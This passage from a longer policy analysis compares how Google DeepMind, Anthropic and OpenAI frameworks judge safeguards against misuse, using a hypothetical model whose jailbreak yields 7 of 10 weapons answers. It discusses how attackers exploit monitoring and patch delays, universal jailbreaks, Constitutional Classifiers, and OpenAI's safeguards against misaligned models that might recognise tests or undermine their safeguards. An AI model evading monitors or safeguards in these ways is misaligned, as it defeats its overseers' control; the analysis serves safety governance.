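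Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217 pages, about eight of them on safeguards against misuse. Those pages present two kinds of evidence, "coverage evaluations" and tests of how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. The report treats cyberattacks separately from chemical and biological harm, and for each it includes a section on independent external testing of the model's capabilities. The part on safeguards has no such section, although outside testers may still have contributed to it.

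thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length of the report but found it frustrating, because he often had no way to tell what the scores meant. Google kept its description of the safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. In a shorter document about the model, the company wrote that its red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". These are probably thresholds for everyday content safety rather than for weapons. Still, they suggest that Google does set pass marks in advance for some tests, even though the framework doesn't require any.

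According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google first gave the model to trusted cybersecurity defenders in its Fairwind Programme and kept working on the safeguards before releasing it to everyone else. The framework encourages this because a small private release may pose much less risk. The company can even skip the capability tests for such a release if the approvers find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had crossed a threshold. But Google DeepMind doesn't give a number for "small", and the programme has 650 partners, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*.

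Outsiders can therefore learn that Google judged its safeguards sufficient and what kinds of tests it ran. But the framework doesn't require the company to publish the safety case, name the people who approved it, or state what result would have led them to reject it.

### Whether a safety case asks for more than a test

A good safety case is harder to produce than a passing test result. Clymer and colleagues argue that existing evaluations of safeguards are a patchwork and difficult to connect to real decisions. If experts spend 60 hours attacking a model and fail, the company has passed Anthropic's 2023 test. It still doesn't know what will happen when thousands of people try for a year, or when someone finds a way to improve the model after release. A safety case can cover both, so a strict reviewer could reject a model that every red-teamer had failed to break. Google DeepMind lists later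 improvements in capability among the things to consider.

A lenient reviewer could also approve one that they had all broken. The company writes the argument and approves it, and it can decide what is acceptable after seeing the results. In version 2.0, it named some of the councils that review its plans for dangerous models, but later versions refer only to a "governance function". According to the GovAI post, readers still can't tell who can block a deployment. thezvi thinks that holistic assessments work in a company with a strong safety culture and fail completely in one that treats safety as a formality. He considers the leading companies' decisions reasonable so far, but adds that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

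Google DeepMind could have required both a robustness target and a safety case. Level 2 of its first framework did this, using a safety case to set the target and a red team to check that the safeguards met it. Clymer and colleagues' worked example also combines the two. Google DeepMind could have set a new target for each model before testing, so the need for flexibility doesn't explain why it removed the requirement to have a target.

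### The test case under versions 1.0 and 3.1

Under version 1.0, whether Google DeepMind could release the test-case model, whose jailbreak yields 7 of 10 answers, depends on which level the company chose, and it never made that choice public. At Level 3 it couldn't deploy the model, because the testers reached the dangerous capability. At Level 2 it couldn't deploy if the target was, say, no more than one usable answer in ten. A target stated as incidents per year would leave more room for dispute, since quick bans might keep the number down. At Level 1 it could deploy, because that level includes red-teaming but doesn't require the safeguards to withstand it. Level 1 would have been a poor choice for a model like this, but a critic could only have objected that it wasn't "appropriate".

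Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind could deploy the model without breaking its policy if it had a safety case and the approval of its governance function. A report calling the residual risk acceptable wouldn't be enough by itself. The jailbreak would count against the safeguards, but the approvers could decide that the bans within 48 hours make up for it, that few people attempt such attacks, or that a competitor's model gives the same answers more easily. They could also limit the release to a few laboratories.

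Google DeepMind would break the policy if it released the model before approval, or if the approvers didn't believe that the evidence supported approval. Leaving the jailbreak out of the safety case would be hard to defend, because the company promises to test the robustness of its safeguards. If the company described the jailbreak in the safety case and explained why it didn't matter much, an outsider could disagree with that conclusion but would have little else to object to.

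## October 2024: Anthropic's red-teaming test becomes one of seven criteria

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on October 15, 2024. Anthropic kept the rule that red-teamers must not get dangerous help from a protected model, but it loosened the wording and made the rule one of seven criteria. It also specified who decides whether the safeguards are adequate, which it had left open in 2023.

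The rewrite followed a review of the policy's first year, in which Anthropic found several small breaches, such as finishing one set of evaluations three days late. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better way of tracking compliance. The case for flexibility is debatable, since the company could identify the three-day breach only because the rule set a specific time limit.

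### The seven criteria

In version 2.0, "ASL-3" refers to a set of safeguards and no longer to a kind of model. A model needs the ASL-3 Deployment Standard once it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic must then satisfy all seven criteria to show that its safeguards are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability".

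| Criterion | What Anthropic has to do | What kind of demand this is |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways someone could misuse the system catastrophically | A document |
| Defence in depth | Build layers of safeguards, each designed to catch what gets past the others | A process |
| Red-teaming | Demonstrate by testing that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get very useful help consistently | A result |
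| Rapid remediation | Show that it will find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully help an attacker | A result, but a predicted one |
| Monitoring | Specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within the accepted range, and set up regular reviews | A document and a process |
| Trusted users | Set rules for giving vetted users a less protected model, and demonstrate that other controls offer equivalent assurance | A document and a result |
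| Third-party environments | Document how models running on a partner's systems will meet the other criteria | A document |

Anthropic could satisfy the criterion on defence in depth with several weak layers of safeguards. It mentioned a high "recall rate", the share of harmful requests that the safeguards catch, only as an example of what layering "might entail". The monitoring criterion was stronger because Anthropic had to choose the evidence beforehand. But it didn't promise to publish its choice, or specify what it would do if the evidence showed too much risk. Separately, it promised to prepare procedures for severe jailbreaks, including restricting access in an emergency.

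Anthropic described the new requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". They are less prescriptive: the 2023 list required classifiers or similar tools and at least 30 days of logs, while version 2.0 calls for "any necessary retention of logs" and doesn't require any particular filter. "More outcome-focused" fairly describes the remediation criterion but not the red-teaming one, because the 2023 policy already required an outcome from red-teaming and stated it more bluntly.

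All seven deployment criteria kept the same wording in versions 2.1 and 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Version 2.1, from March 31, 2025, mainly added and split capability thresholds. Version 2.2, from May 14, changed a footnote about which insiders the security safeguards must stop.

Version 2.1 included a looser adequacy test for a different danger. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company would have to make a case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". Anthropic listed the kinds of evidence this case would cover, such as evidence on the model's alignment, but did not specify what the evidence had to show, so the test relied on a holistic judgement.

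### The red-teaming clause, phrase by phrase

In 2023, the model passed if world-class experts failed to elicit information that significantly enables catastrophic misuse. Nearly every part of that test changed.

| Wording in version 2.0 | 2023 counterpart | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources" | World-class experts working with prompt engineers | Could make the test easier or harder |
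| "highly unlikely" | The experts fail | Mostly clarifies |
| "consistently" | Frequency is one of several factors | Lowers the bar |
| "generally accessible systems" | Every form of access | Mostly clarifies, but exempts internal use |
| "greatly increases" | "Significantly enables" | Lowers the bar |
| "relative to other available tools" | Search engines and textbooks, but not other companies' models | Unclear |

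The old test required the experts to fail, while the new one uses their results as evidence about what real attackers could do, which is closer to the actual danger. If the experts break the safeguards, Anthropic can argue that a less skilled attacker would have failed. But if the experts fail after 60 hours, that may not be enough, because Anthropic's definition of the weapons threshold assumes an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend.

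"Highly unlikely" mostly makes explicit an uncertainty already in the 2023 test, which also depended on experts not finding a jailbreak in the time they had. Anthropic didn't attach a probability to the phrase, though, so one person might take it to mean a chance of one in 20 and another, one in 10,000.

The word "consistently" probably weakens the test most. In 2023, testers who extracted one complete and accurate weapons protocol could have stopped a release, even if they couldn't repeat it. Under the October 2024 version, the safeguards fail only if an attacker can do this reliably, and Anthropic didn't specify whether that means on most attempts or on most questions. A jailbreak that works one time in ten isn't consistent, but an attacker can try it ten times. The word makes more sense for novices, who may not be able to tell the one correct protocol from nine wrong ones.

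"Greatly" is a higher standard than "significantly", so the policy's two tests don't match. A model needs ASL-3 safeguards if it can "significantly help" someone make a weapon. The safeguards are good enough if attackers can't consistently get information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause catastrophic harm. Read literally, the policy would let safeguards pass even if the model still gave attackers significant help. The remediation criterion uses a third word, with Anthropic promising to fix jailbreaks before they "meaningfully" help an attacker. Anthropic may have intended all three words to mean the same thing, but a company under pressure to release a model could exploit the different wording.

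The comparison with "other available tools" is harder to interpret, but the evidence better supports a strict reading that excludes competitors' models, even though a competitor's chatbot is an available tool in ordinary English. In 2023, Anthropic left those models out of its baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom", and it wrote in version 2.0 that it aims to measure risk relative to the world in 2023. In a separate footnote, it wrote that it "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic would hardly need this footnote if the red-teaming criterion already let it count competitors' models.

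Anthropic limited the test to "generally accessible systems", which covered every product open to the public. For internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, it would rely on access controls and monitoring instead. It had already allowed for vetted users in 2023, but exempting its own staff loosened the policy, because Anthropic had previously listed the ASL-3 deployment measures as necessary for internal as well as external use.

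The remediation requirement became tougher. Under the 2023 rule, Anthropic had to patch a jailbreak promptly once it learned of one. Version 2.0 requires it to show, before release, that it will both find and fix jailbreaks. Finding them may well be harder, because an attacker with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. However, Anthropic dropped the requirement's only number, the example of patching within half the time in which harm could occur.

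### Why Anthropic set no pass mark

In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped its 2023 estimate of how long red-teaming would take. In a new footnote, it declined to specify the number of hours, the testers' level of access or the "pass-fail criteria". It said a principled threshold depends on other factors, such as the quality of its monitoring and how fast it can respond to jailbreaks.

The attacker from the first section, who needs 60 answers and can collect three a day, shows why. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that finding a working jailbreak takes 40 hours. If the company needs a month to notice, the attacker can finish in 20 days with one jailbreak. If the company patches each jailbreak within two days, the attacker gets only six answers from each and needs 400 hours to find the ten required. The red team would report a jailbreak after 40 hours in both cases, but that result is far more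 worrying in the first.

Anthropic's plans at the time fit this reasoning. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding description of its future ASL-3 deployment safeguards, which would have four layers:

- access controls that adjust the protections to the type of user
- classifiers that screen questions and answers in real time
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model might scan the text and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one
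- detection of jailbreaks after the fact, followed by patching and retraining of the classifiers

The slower monitoring and the patching would often act after a user already had an answer, so a red team that counted only usable answers would miss most of their effect.

A company can't sensibly choose a pass mark for red-teaming until it knows how well the rest of its system works. But it can then choose one before testing begins, as Google DeepMind had described for its Level 2 safeguards. Anthropic promised to specify the evidence in advance for monitoring, but not for red-teaming.

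Anthropic continued to treat red-teaming as a test a model could fail. It wrote in its changelog that generally accessible systems must still pass "intensive red-teaming", and it repeated its 2023 warning that a model with public weights might never pass.

### The Safeguards Report and the people who approve it

Anthropic's staff write a Safeguards Report in which they document the safeguards, make "an affirmative case" that the safeguards satisfy the standard, and recommend whether to deploy. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model, who can't rely on a lack of evidence that the safeguards are failing.

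The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination". In October 2024 these were Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. If they decide to go ahead, they must share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release, but neither has to approve it. In version 2.0, Anthropic mistakenly promised to send the board the report on the model's capabilities, which it corrected to the Safeguards Report in version 2.1.

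Anthropic also seeks feedback from staff and outside experts, mainly to improve its methods for next time. For "high-stakes issues", the two executives will "likely" ask for this feedback before deciding. They must re-approve the safeguards at least once a year.

If Anthropic can't make the case, it "will restrict model deployment and further scaling" (training more capable models). A footnote weakens the restriction on scaling, because Anthropic considers the ASL-3 security safeguards sufficient for continued training even if the deployment safeguards fall short. Failing the red-teaming criterion would therefore hold up a release but not necessarily the training of the next model.

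Formally, Amodei and Kaplan had less freedom than the approvers at Google DeepMind, who may accept a model if they find the added risk acceptable. The two executives had to find that the safeguards met the criteria. But if the policy is "unintentionally ambiguous", Anthropic follows the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and tries to clarify the wording in the next update. The red-teaming criterion tests an outcome but sets no pass mark, so the people who decide whether attackers can "consistently" get help also decide what "consistently" means.

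Outsiders have few means of checking the result. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its reports when it deploys a model, and to commission a third-party review about once a year. The reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures and doesn't assess "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that a Safeguards Report existed and that the right people had approved it, even if its argument was poor. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board.

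### Interim measures

If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic cannot yet put in place, the same two executives can approve interim measures, which must provide "the same level of assurance" as the standard but are faster or simpler to implement. Anthropic's examples include blocking the model's responses, switching to a less capable model for one subject, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. If no interim measure reduces the risk enough, Anthropic will withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. It expected this to be rare.

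Simple measures can be effective. A model that refuses to discuss virology at all may be safer than one with an elaborate classifier, though much less useful to virologists. The weakness is that Anthropic doesn't expressly require a Safeguards Report or a red-teaming result to establish that interim measures provide equal assurance, although the executives share a plan with the board and the Trust.

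Anthropic also set no deadline. A commenter on Anthropic's LessWrong announcement thought the rule was probably meant for models that turn out more dangerous than Anthropic had believed. But the commenter wrote that the rule seemed to allow "more or less indefinite deployment" under interim measures, with no plan for what happens if the full standard proves unworkable. The commenter considered this slightly worse than the 2023 policy, which at least promised a detailed post-mortem and a policy change after such an emergency.

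### Criticism on LessWrong

The harshest comment on the announcement came from a reader who thought Anthropic had replaced red lines with the personal judgment of Amodei and Kaplan, even though a chief executive is "hugely incentivized" to deploy. Another reader replied that the 2023 policy hadn't fully specified its evaluations either, and that the executives can only approve or reject a case staff have already made, so they can block a release but not force one.

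The critic withdrew part of the complaint but maintained that the conditions had become weaker. The critic wrote that the company had probably been "crudely eyeballing the risk" under the old policy anyway, but that it was disappointing to see this much subjectivity written into the rules. The exchange was mostly about tests of what models can do, but the criticism applies at least as well to the safeguards. The veto there is less reassuring than it sounds because the staff who make the case work for the chief executive.

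A more sympathetic critic on the forum accepted that Anthropic couldn't sensibly choose its exact safeguards years ahead, and that it was therefore reasonable to promise something like a safety case. But if the policy doesn't define adequate safeguards, the critic argued, much depends on the procedure for judging them, and that procedure was little more than two executives deciding. The critic wanted strong third-party audits.

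An Anthropic employee answered that no outside organisation seemed able to carry out such an audit at the time, and pointed to the company's commitment to seek expert feedback and its funding for new evaluators. Someone from METR, an obvious candidate for the work, agreed that METR had limited capacity but thought that companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. The METR reply is more convincing on safeguards, because an auditor could read the Safeguards Report and publish an opinion on whether the evidence supported it without repeating the red-teaming. Other replies from Anthropic staff dealt with capability testing and did not address the new red-teaming wording.

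### The test case under versions 2.0 to 2.2

To release the test-case model, Anthropic would have to argue in its report that the safeguards met all seven criteria, not just call the residual risk acceptable. It would struggle to make that argument for red-teaming and remediation.

A jailbreak that yields usable answers to 7 of 10 weapons questions seems to provide help consistently. Anthropic could reply that real attackers would be highly unlikely to find it. That is plausible if the testers needed weeks to find it, but much less so if they needed an afternoon. Anthropic could also argue that the seven answers help an attacker significantly but not greatly. Or it could use its footnote to justify a lenient pass mark because it bans most offending accounts within 48 hours.

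These arguments don't help much with remediation. A ban removes one user, perhaps too late, and leaves the jailbreak working for others. Releasing the model with the jailbreak unpatched would therefore probably break the policy, though this is less clear than under the 2023 wording.

If Anthropic patched the jailbreak and showed that it would catch similar ones quickly, the two executives could approve the release. The policy doesn't expressly require a second round of red-teaming first. As an interim measure, they could also leave the jailbreak unpatched and block the model from answering questions about the relevant biology. As in 2023, the classifier's failure wouldn't by itself violate the policy.

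## April 2025: OpenAI requires safeguards that “sufficiently minimize” risk

OpenAI adopted version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025. Under the 2023 beta, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with its safeguards on. Version 2 drops that score and lets OpenAI release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently minimize" by a number, a named test or a required result, but its staff must set their own pass mark for each safeguard.

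### What High and Critical models need

Version 2 replaces the four risk levels with two capability thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while one with Critical capability creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. For example, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021.

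A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The safeguards that OpenAI lists for High models depend on the kind of danger:

| Area | What OpenAI lists for a High model |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
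| Cyberattacks | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement, meaning faster AI research | Security controls |

Surprisingly, the last row lists only protection of the weights for a model at the High level of self-improvement. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, OpenAI would apparently be willing to sell access to such a model with only that safeguard in place. The general rule still requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, so OpenAI might need to do more.

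OpenAI had not yet written a standard for Critical models, and in all three areas it promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet one. This is the firmest commitment in the framework, because the model's abilities trigger the halt regardless of anyone's view of the residual risk. However, OpenAI decides how strict the standard will be and when it is ready. The company expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described an update as future work two weeks before OpenAI designated its first Critical model.

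### Why OpenAI stopped scoring the protected model

OpenAI no longer repeats its evaluations with the safeguards on. It measures dangerous abilities on a model that rarely refuses, so a model rated High keeps that rating when OpenAI releases it.

OpenAI now rightly calls the old method "flawed", because even weak refusals could produce a low score. Examining each safeguard separately and asking how an attacker might get past it is a better test of whether the protection works.

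But OpenAI could have changed how it assessed safeguards and kept "medium" as the limit. "Medium" described how much help a weapons-maker could still get from the protected model, and experts could have tested for that by attacking the safeguards. Instead, OpenAI removed the two lower levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work, although "medium" had been the condition for release.

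thezvi called the new rule "a rather large retreat on the commitments" but also "not a functional change", since OpenAI had always planned to deal with dangerous models by adding safeguards. Both descriptions are fair. OpenAI's engineers would probably do much the same work under either version. Outsiders lose more. Under the beta, a critic could at least have tried to prove a "medium" score wrong. Under version 2, OpenAI could reply that the weakness is real but the risk is still small enough.

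### From the Safeguards Report to the decision

The procedure for a new model has six steps:

1. Staff run automated evaluations of its dangerous abilities, with warning levels that they have set in advance, and write a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more study.
3. Staff identify the plausible ways in which the planned deployment could lead to severe harm. They choose safeguards for each, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and an "efficacy threshold" for it.
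4. Staff write a Safeguards Report.
5. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and makes a recommendation.
6. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides.

The Safeguards Report should identify each route to severe harm and the safeguards against it, describe how well those safeguards work, assess the residual risk, and note any important limitations. OpenAI acknowledges that the idea parallels Anthropic's policy. But Anthropic's staff had to argue that their safeguards met seven criteria, while OpenAI's staff have to supply information, and the framework has no comparable list of criteria for judging it.

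The efficacy threshold in step 3 is the closest thing to an outcome test in version 2. Staff might decide, for example, that a classifier must block 99% of dangerous questions. They would probably set the threshold before the final assessment, because doing so is part of choosing the safeguard. But OpenAI gives no example of a threshold, doesn't promise to publish any, and doesn't explain what happens if a safeguard misses its threshold. The Safeguards Report must cover efficacy in general, and the advisory group must consider how effective the safeguards are, but neither requirement mentions the threshold. OpenAI could therefore release a model even if its classifier missed the threshold.

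The advisory group weighs the model's abilities, the harm they could lead to, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend deployment if it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient. Otherwise it can ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of release. It also commits to making its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

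As in the beta, the chief executive can reject the group's advice or decide without it, and the board can reverse the decision. Version 2 expressly adds "accepting any residual risks" to the chief executive's responsibilities. It also slightly weakens the board's role by omitting OpenAI's 2023 promises that leadership would consult the board when appointing the advisory group and that the board would receive documents without having to ask. The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports.

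Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the framework's clauses by how strongly they bind the people they apply to, on a scale that includes "allows", "encourages", "requests" and "demands". They concluded that the framework requests some safety measures but demands none, partly because the chief executive can bypass the advisory group and partly because the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file". The objection about the PDF would apply to any voluntary policy. The objection about the chief executive is more serious, but it doesn't quite support their conclusion, because OpenAI writes that High models "must" have sufficient safeguards and doesn't exempt the chief executive from this rule. The chief executive may disagree with the advisory group about whether the safeguards are sufficient, but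 may not release a model whose safeguards he or she believes are insufficient, a distinction that only the board could enforce in practice.

OpenAI promises to publish some of its results for major deployments, including the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deploying. For a model above the High threshold, it will also publish information about the safeguards, which it may summarise or redact to protect safety or intellectual property. It doesn't promise to publish the Safeguards Report. Outside testers will attack the safeguards if OpenAI decides the release warrants it and if good testers are available. This is weaker than the beta's promise of independent audits.

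### How much risk may remain

The framework doesn't set a numerical standard for how well safeguards must work, although it uses numbers elsewhere. OpenAI specifies how many deaths count as severe harm, but not what probability of those deaths is acceptable after release. It also specifies how much faster AI research must become before a model counts as Critical for self-improvement. It could have been equally specific about safeguards, for instance by limiting how many weapons questions an expert team can get the model to answer in 200 hours.

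To "minimize" a risk would mean reducing it as far as possible, but "sufficiently" removes that requirement without setting another limit. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI writes that safeguards should "sufficiently reduce" the risk, that it must have "sufficiently mitigated" the risk, and that the advisory group should help keep residual risks at "acceptable levels". The other phrases probably mean the same as "acceptable levels". If so, OpenAI's test is close to Google DeepMind's, which also depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

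The main explanation of the standard is in an appendix. OpenAI can meet the standard by showing that safeguards have "sufficiently addressed" every plausible known route to severe harm. This explains what OpenAI has to examine, but it doesn't define "sufficiently" or specify how much risk may remain.

### Safeguards against misuse

For misuse, OpenAI lists three claims it could make about its safeguards. "One or more" of them must cover each known route to severe harm.

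| Claim | What OpenAI would have to establish | Evidence it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Users can't get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks | Red-teaming that records the resources needed to succeed; how often jailbreaks appeared in past deployments; public rewards for finding jailbreaks; standard jailbreak tests |
| Usage monitoring | If the model does help, automated and human monitors stop the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Red-teaming of each monitor; how fast human reviewers respond; time taken to patch a new jailbreak; how many accounts red-teamers can open undetected |
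| Trust-based access | The people with access won't use the model in a way that creates a risk of severe harm | Gradual release to wider groups, with careful monitoring for abuse |

No single claim is required. For example, if monitoring sufficiently covers a particular route, OpenAI doesn't have to show that the model resists jailbreaks. OpenAI warns that the safeguards and evidence it lists are examples rather than a definitive list. The three claims may not be exhaustive either, since OpenAI writes only that it "can" meet the standard this way.

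The robustness claim is demanding if OpenAI relies on it alone. Under that claim, users "cannot" obtain the dangerous help, so one practical jailbreak would seem to disprove it, much as a successful attack would have meant failing Anthropic's 2023 test. But OpenAI can then argue that monitoring compensates for the jailbreak. The monitoring claim is looser, because OpenAI decides what scale of harm is "unacceptable" and what response time is "acceptable".

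The suggested evidence also varies in quality. Measuring the resources that red-teamers need is useful because it shows how much effort an attack would take. The frequency of jailbreaks in past deployments is much weaker evidence, since most users never look for a weapons jailbreak and one skilled group might be enough to cause a disaster. For trust-based access, the suggested evidence comes from giving more people access and watching what they do, which could reveal a mistake only after some users already had the model.

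thezvi thinks these measures would make misuse a lot harder without making it impossible, and would mostly gain time. He also objects to limiting the argument to known and plausible routes. This may work while people can anticipate what a model will do, he argues, but it fails against a model that knows more than they do. The objection is strongest for the misaligned models covered in the next part of the appendix. Ordinary misuse can also take an unexpected form, but the company has to start with the routes it can identify.

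### Safeguards against a misaligned model

OpenAI lists five claims about misaligned models, and again "one or more" for each route to harm will do.

| Claim | Evidence OpenAI suggests |
|---|---|
| The model can't carry out the harmful task on its own | Evaluations of how well it completes long tasks without human direction |
| It consistently applies human values | Red-teaming in artificial environments; no significant evidence of failures in past deployments |
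| It consistently follows instructions that rule out the harm | Large-scale use or realistic testing |
| Human and AI overseers detect and stop harmful actions | Red-teamers train a harmful agent, or pretend to be one, to see whether the monitors catch it |
| The system gives it no means of causing the harm | Attacks on the restrictions; tests of whether the model can bypass simpler, weaker versions of them |

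OpenAI may therefore assume that the model is misaligned and show that it still couldn't do the damage, rather than show that it is aligned. This is sensible, because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a model that might recognise a test or misbehave only rarely. Testing the monitors with a deliberately harmful agent avoids that problem, since the result doesn't depend on how the real model behaves. But OpenAI could instead rely on the second or third claim alone, supported mainly by behavioural evidence.

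The framework clearly requires these safeguards only for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability. OpenAI lists a separate report on misalignment as a "potential response" if a model with High or Critical capabilities can also complete long sequences of harmful actions without human direction. thezvi found the narrow scope odd, because OpenAI writes that "several" kinds of dangerous ability create this risk. If a dangerous model tries to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI's potential response is to make sure the argument for the safeguards holds up against that behaviour. This alarmed him more. He thinks a company that finds such a model shouldn't be considering a release at all.

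### When another company has weaker safeguards

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it may change its requirements only in the same area of danger. Three further conditions apply:

- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
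- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

In 2023, Anthropic had ruled out this kind of comparison with competitors. Google DeepMind later adopted it without requiring an announcement. OpenAI's conditions are better than none, because if OpenAI has to announce that it is weakening its safeguards, both it and the competitor will face questions from journalists and regulators.

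Coggins and colleagues think the clause supports the view that AI companies will race to the bottom without regulation. thezvi was more sympathetic to it, since a precaution may achieve little once someone else has released the same ability. But he worried that OpenAI could use the excuse when it doesn't apply, particularly if the competitor's model is less capable. He would require OpenAI to name the competitor and explain what it had done. He also suggested that a trusted third party check that OpenAI's protections include everything the competitor does and more, because otherwise two companies could each accuse the other of being the reckless one.

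OpenAI could also avoid the conditions. When its advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it already considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards on competitors' models. The group could therefore find fairly weak safeguards sufficient because a competitor's are weaker still. OpenAI might not regard this as lowering its requirements, and then it wouldn't have to announce anything. A careful company would apply the three conditions here too, but the framework doesn't clearly require it to.

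### Whether the requirements became stronger

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "clearer operational guidance" and "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize risk. The guidance is clearer than in the beta, which didn't require a report linking each danger to a safeguard and barely discussed how a company might protect itself from its own model. Under Version 2, a safeguards assessment also applies only to a particular kind of release, so OpenAI has to reconsider it if it lets users fine-tune the model or publishes its weights.

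The claim about stronger requirements is harder to support because the framework says little about how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards will hold. Everyone wants the risk from a dangerous model to be sufficiently small, so agreeing to that standard commits the company to very little. The advisory group must be "confident", but OpenAI doesn't explain what would justify confidence. OpenAI's best counterargument would be the efficacy thresholds, which could be strict, but readers can't see them and OpenAI doesn't promise to hold back a model that misses one.

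thezvi went further and called the framework a "trust us" document that "does not commit OpenAI to anything". That is an exaggeration. If OpenAI continued to develop a Critical model without having specified any safeguards for it, or secretly lowered its requirements because of a competitor, it would break its policy. He is right, though, that the chief executive can change the rules. Proposed amendments go to the advisory group for a recommendation, and then the same executive who approves releases makes the decision, subject to reversal by the board.

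### Could OpenAI release the test-case model?

The test-case model is past the High threshold for biology, and a jailbreak gets usable answers to 7 of 10 weapons questions. OpenAI could probably release it without breaking version 2 if the company had completed the Safeguards Report and its leadership believed the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk.

The jailbreak makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that its safeguards are robust, so it would have to rely on monitoring. If OpenAI bans attackers too late to stop them, an honest advisory group would ask for a patch or a stronger classifier. OpenAI could also offer the model only to trusted laboratories.

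Suppose staff had decided beforehand that the classifier must limit attackers to one usable answer in ten. Seven in ten would clearly fail that test, but nothing in the framework expressly prevents the advisory group from recommending release because other safeguards make up for the failure. If the group advised against release, the chief executive could overrule it. Overruling the group wouldn't itself be a breach, but releasing the model while believing the safeguards insufficient would be. An outsider would have great difficulty proving what the chief executive believed.

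If someone discovered the same jailbreak a week after release, OpenAI would have to check the report and review whether its safeguards were still sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to withdraw the model or restrict access during the review.

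## May 2025: Anthropic applies its criteria for the first time

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.2 of its policy, adopted eight days earlier with a change to its security rules, required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous unless the company could show that the model fell well short of the weapons threshold. Anthropic couldn't show this for Opus 4, which did clearly better than its previous model on some weapons-related tests. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the step as a precaution. The company was still working out whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, and might drop them if it didn't.

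Anthropic had only promised to publish a summary of its argument that the safeguards were good enough, but it released a redacted version of the whole document, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). In the report, Anthropic concludes that it met the standard. Most of the report's measurements concern one safeguard, the Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic later made part of a minimum standard.

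### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to recognise dangerous questions and answers. Staff first write a "constitution", a list in plain English of what users may and may not get help with. For chemical weapons, the list allows help with school chemistry but not with purifying restricted chemicals. A model that has not been trained to refuse requests then writes many example questions and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. Anthropic translates and rephrases these for variety and trains the classifiers on them. To cover a new danger, staff edit the list and generate new examples.

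The original system had two classifiers. One reads the user's question. The other reads the answer while the model is writing it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)

which is the probability that the complete answer will be harmful (y = 1), given its first k tokens. If the estimate rises above a set threshold, the answer stops there. A lower threshold blocks more attacks and also more harmless questions, so a figure for how well the classifiers resist attack means little without the refusal rate beside it.

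### The January 2025 study

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompting approaches that reliably get past the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries" in a domain and yield highly detailed, specific answers. They reason that a novice can't check the model's answers and so needs them to be reliable, and that making a weapon takes many steps, so the attacker needs help with most of them.

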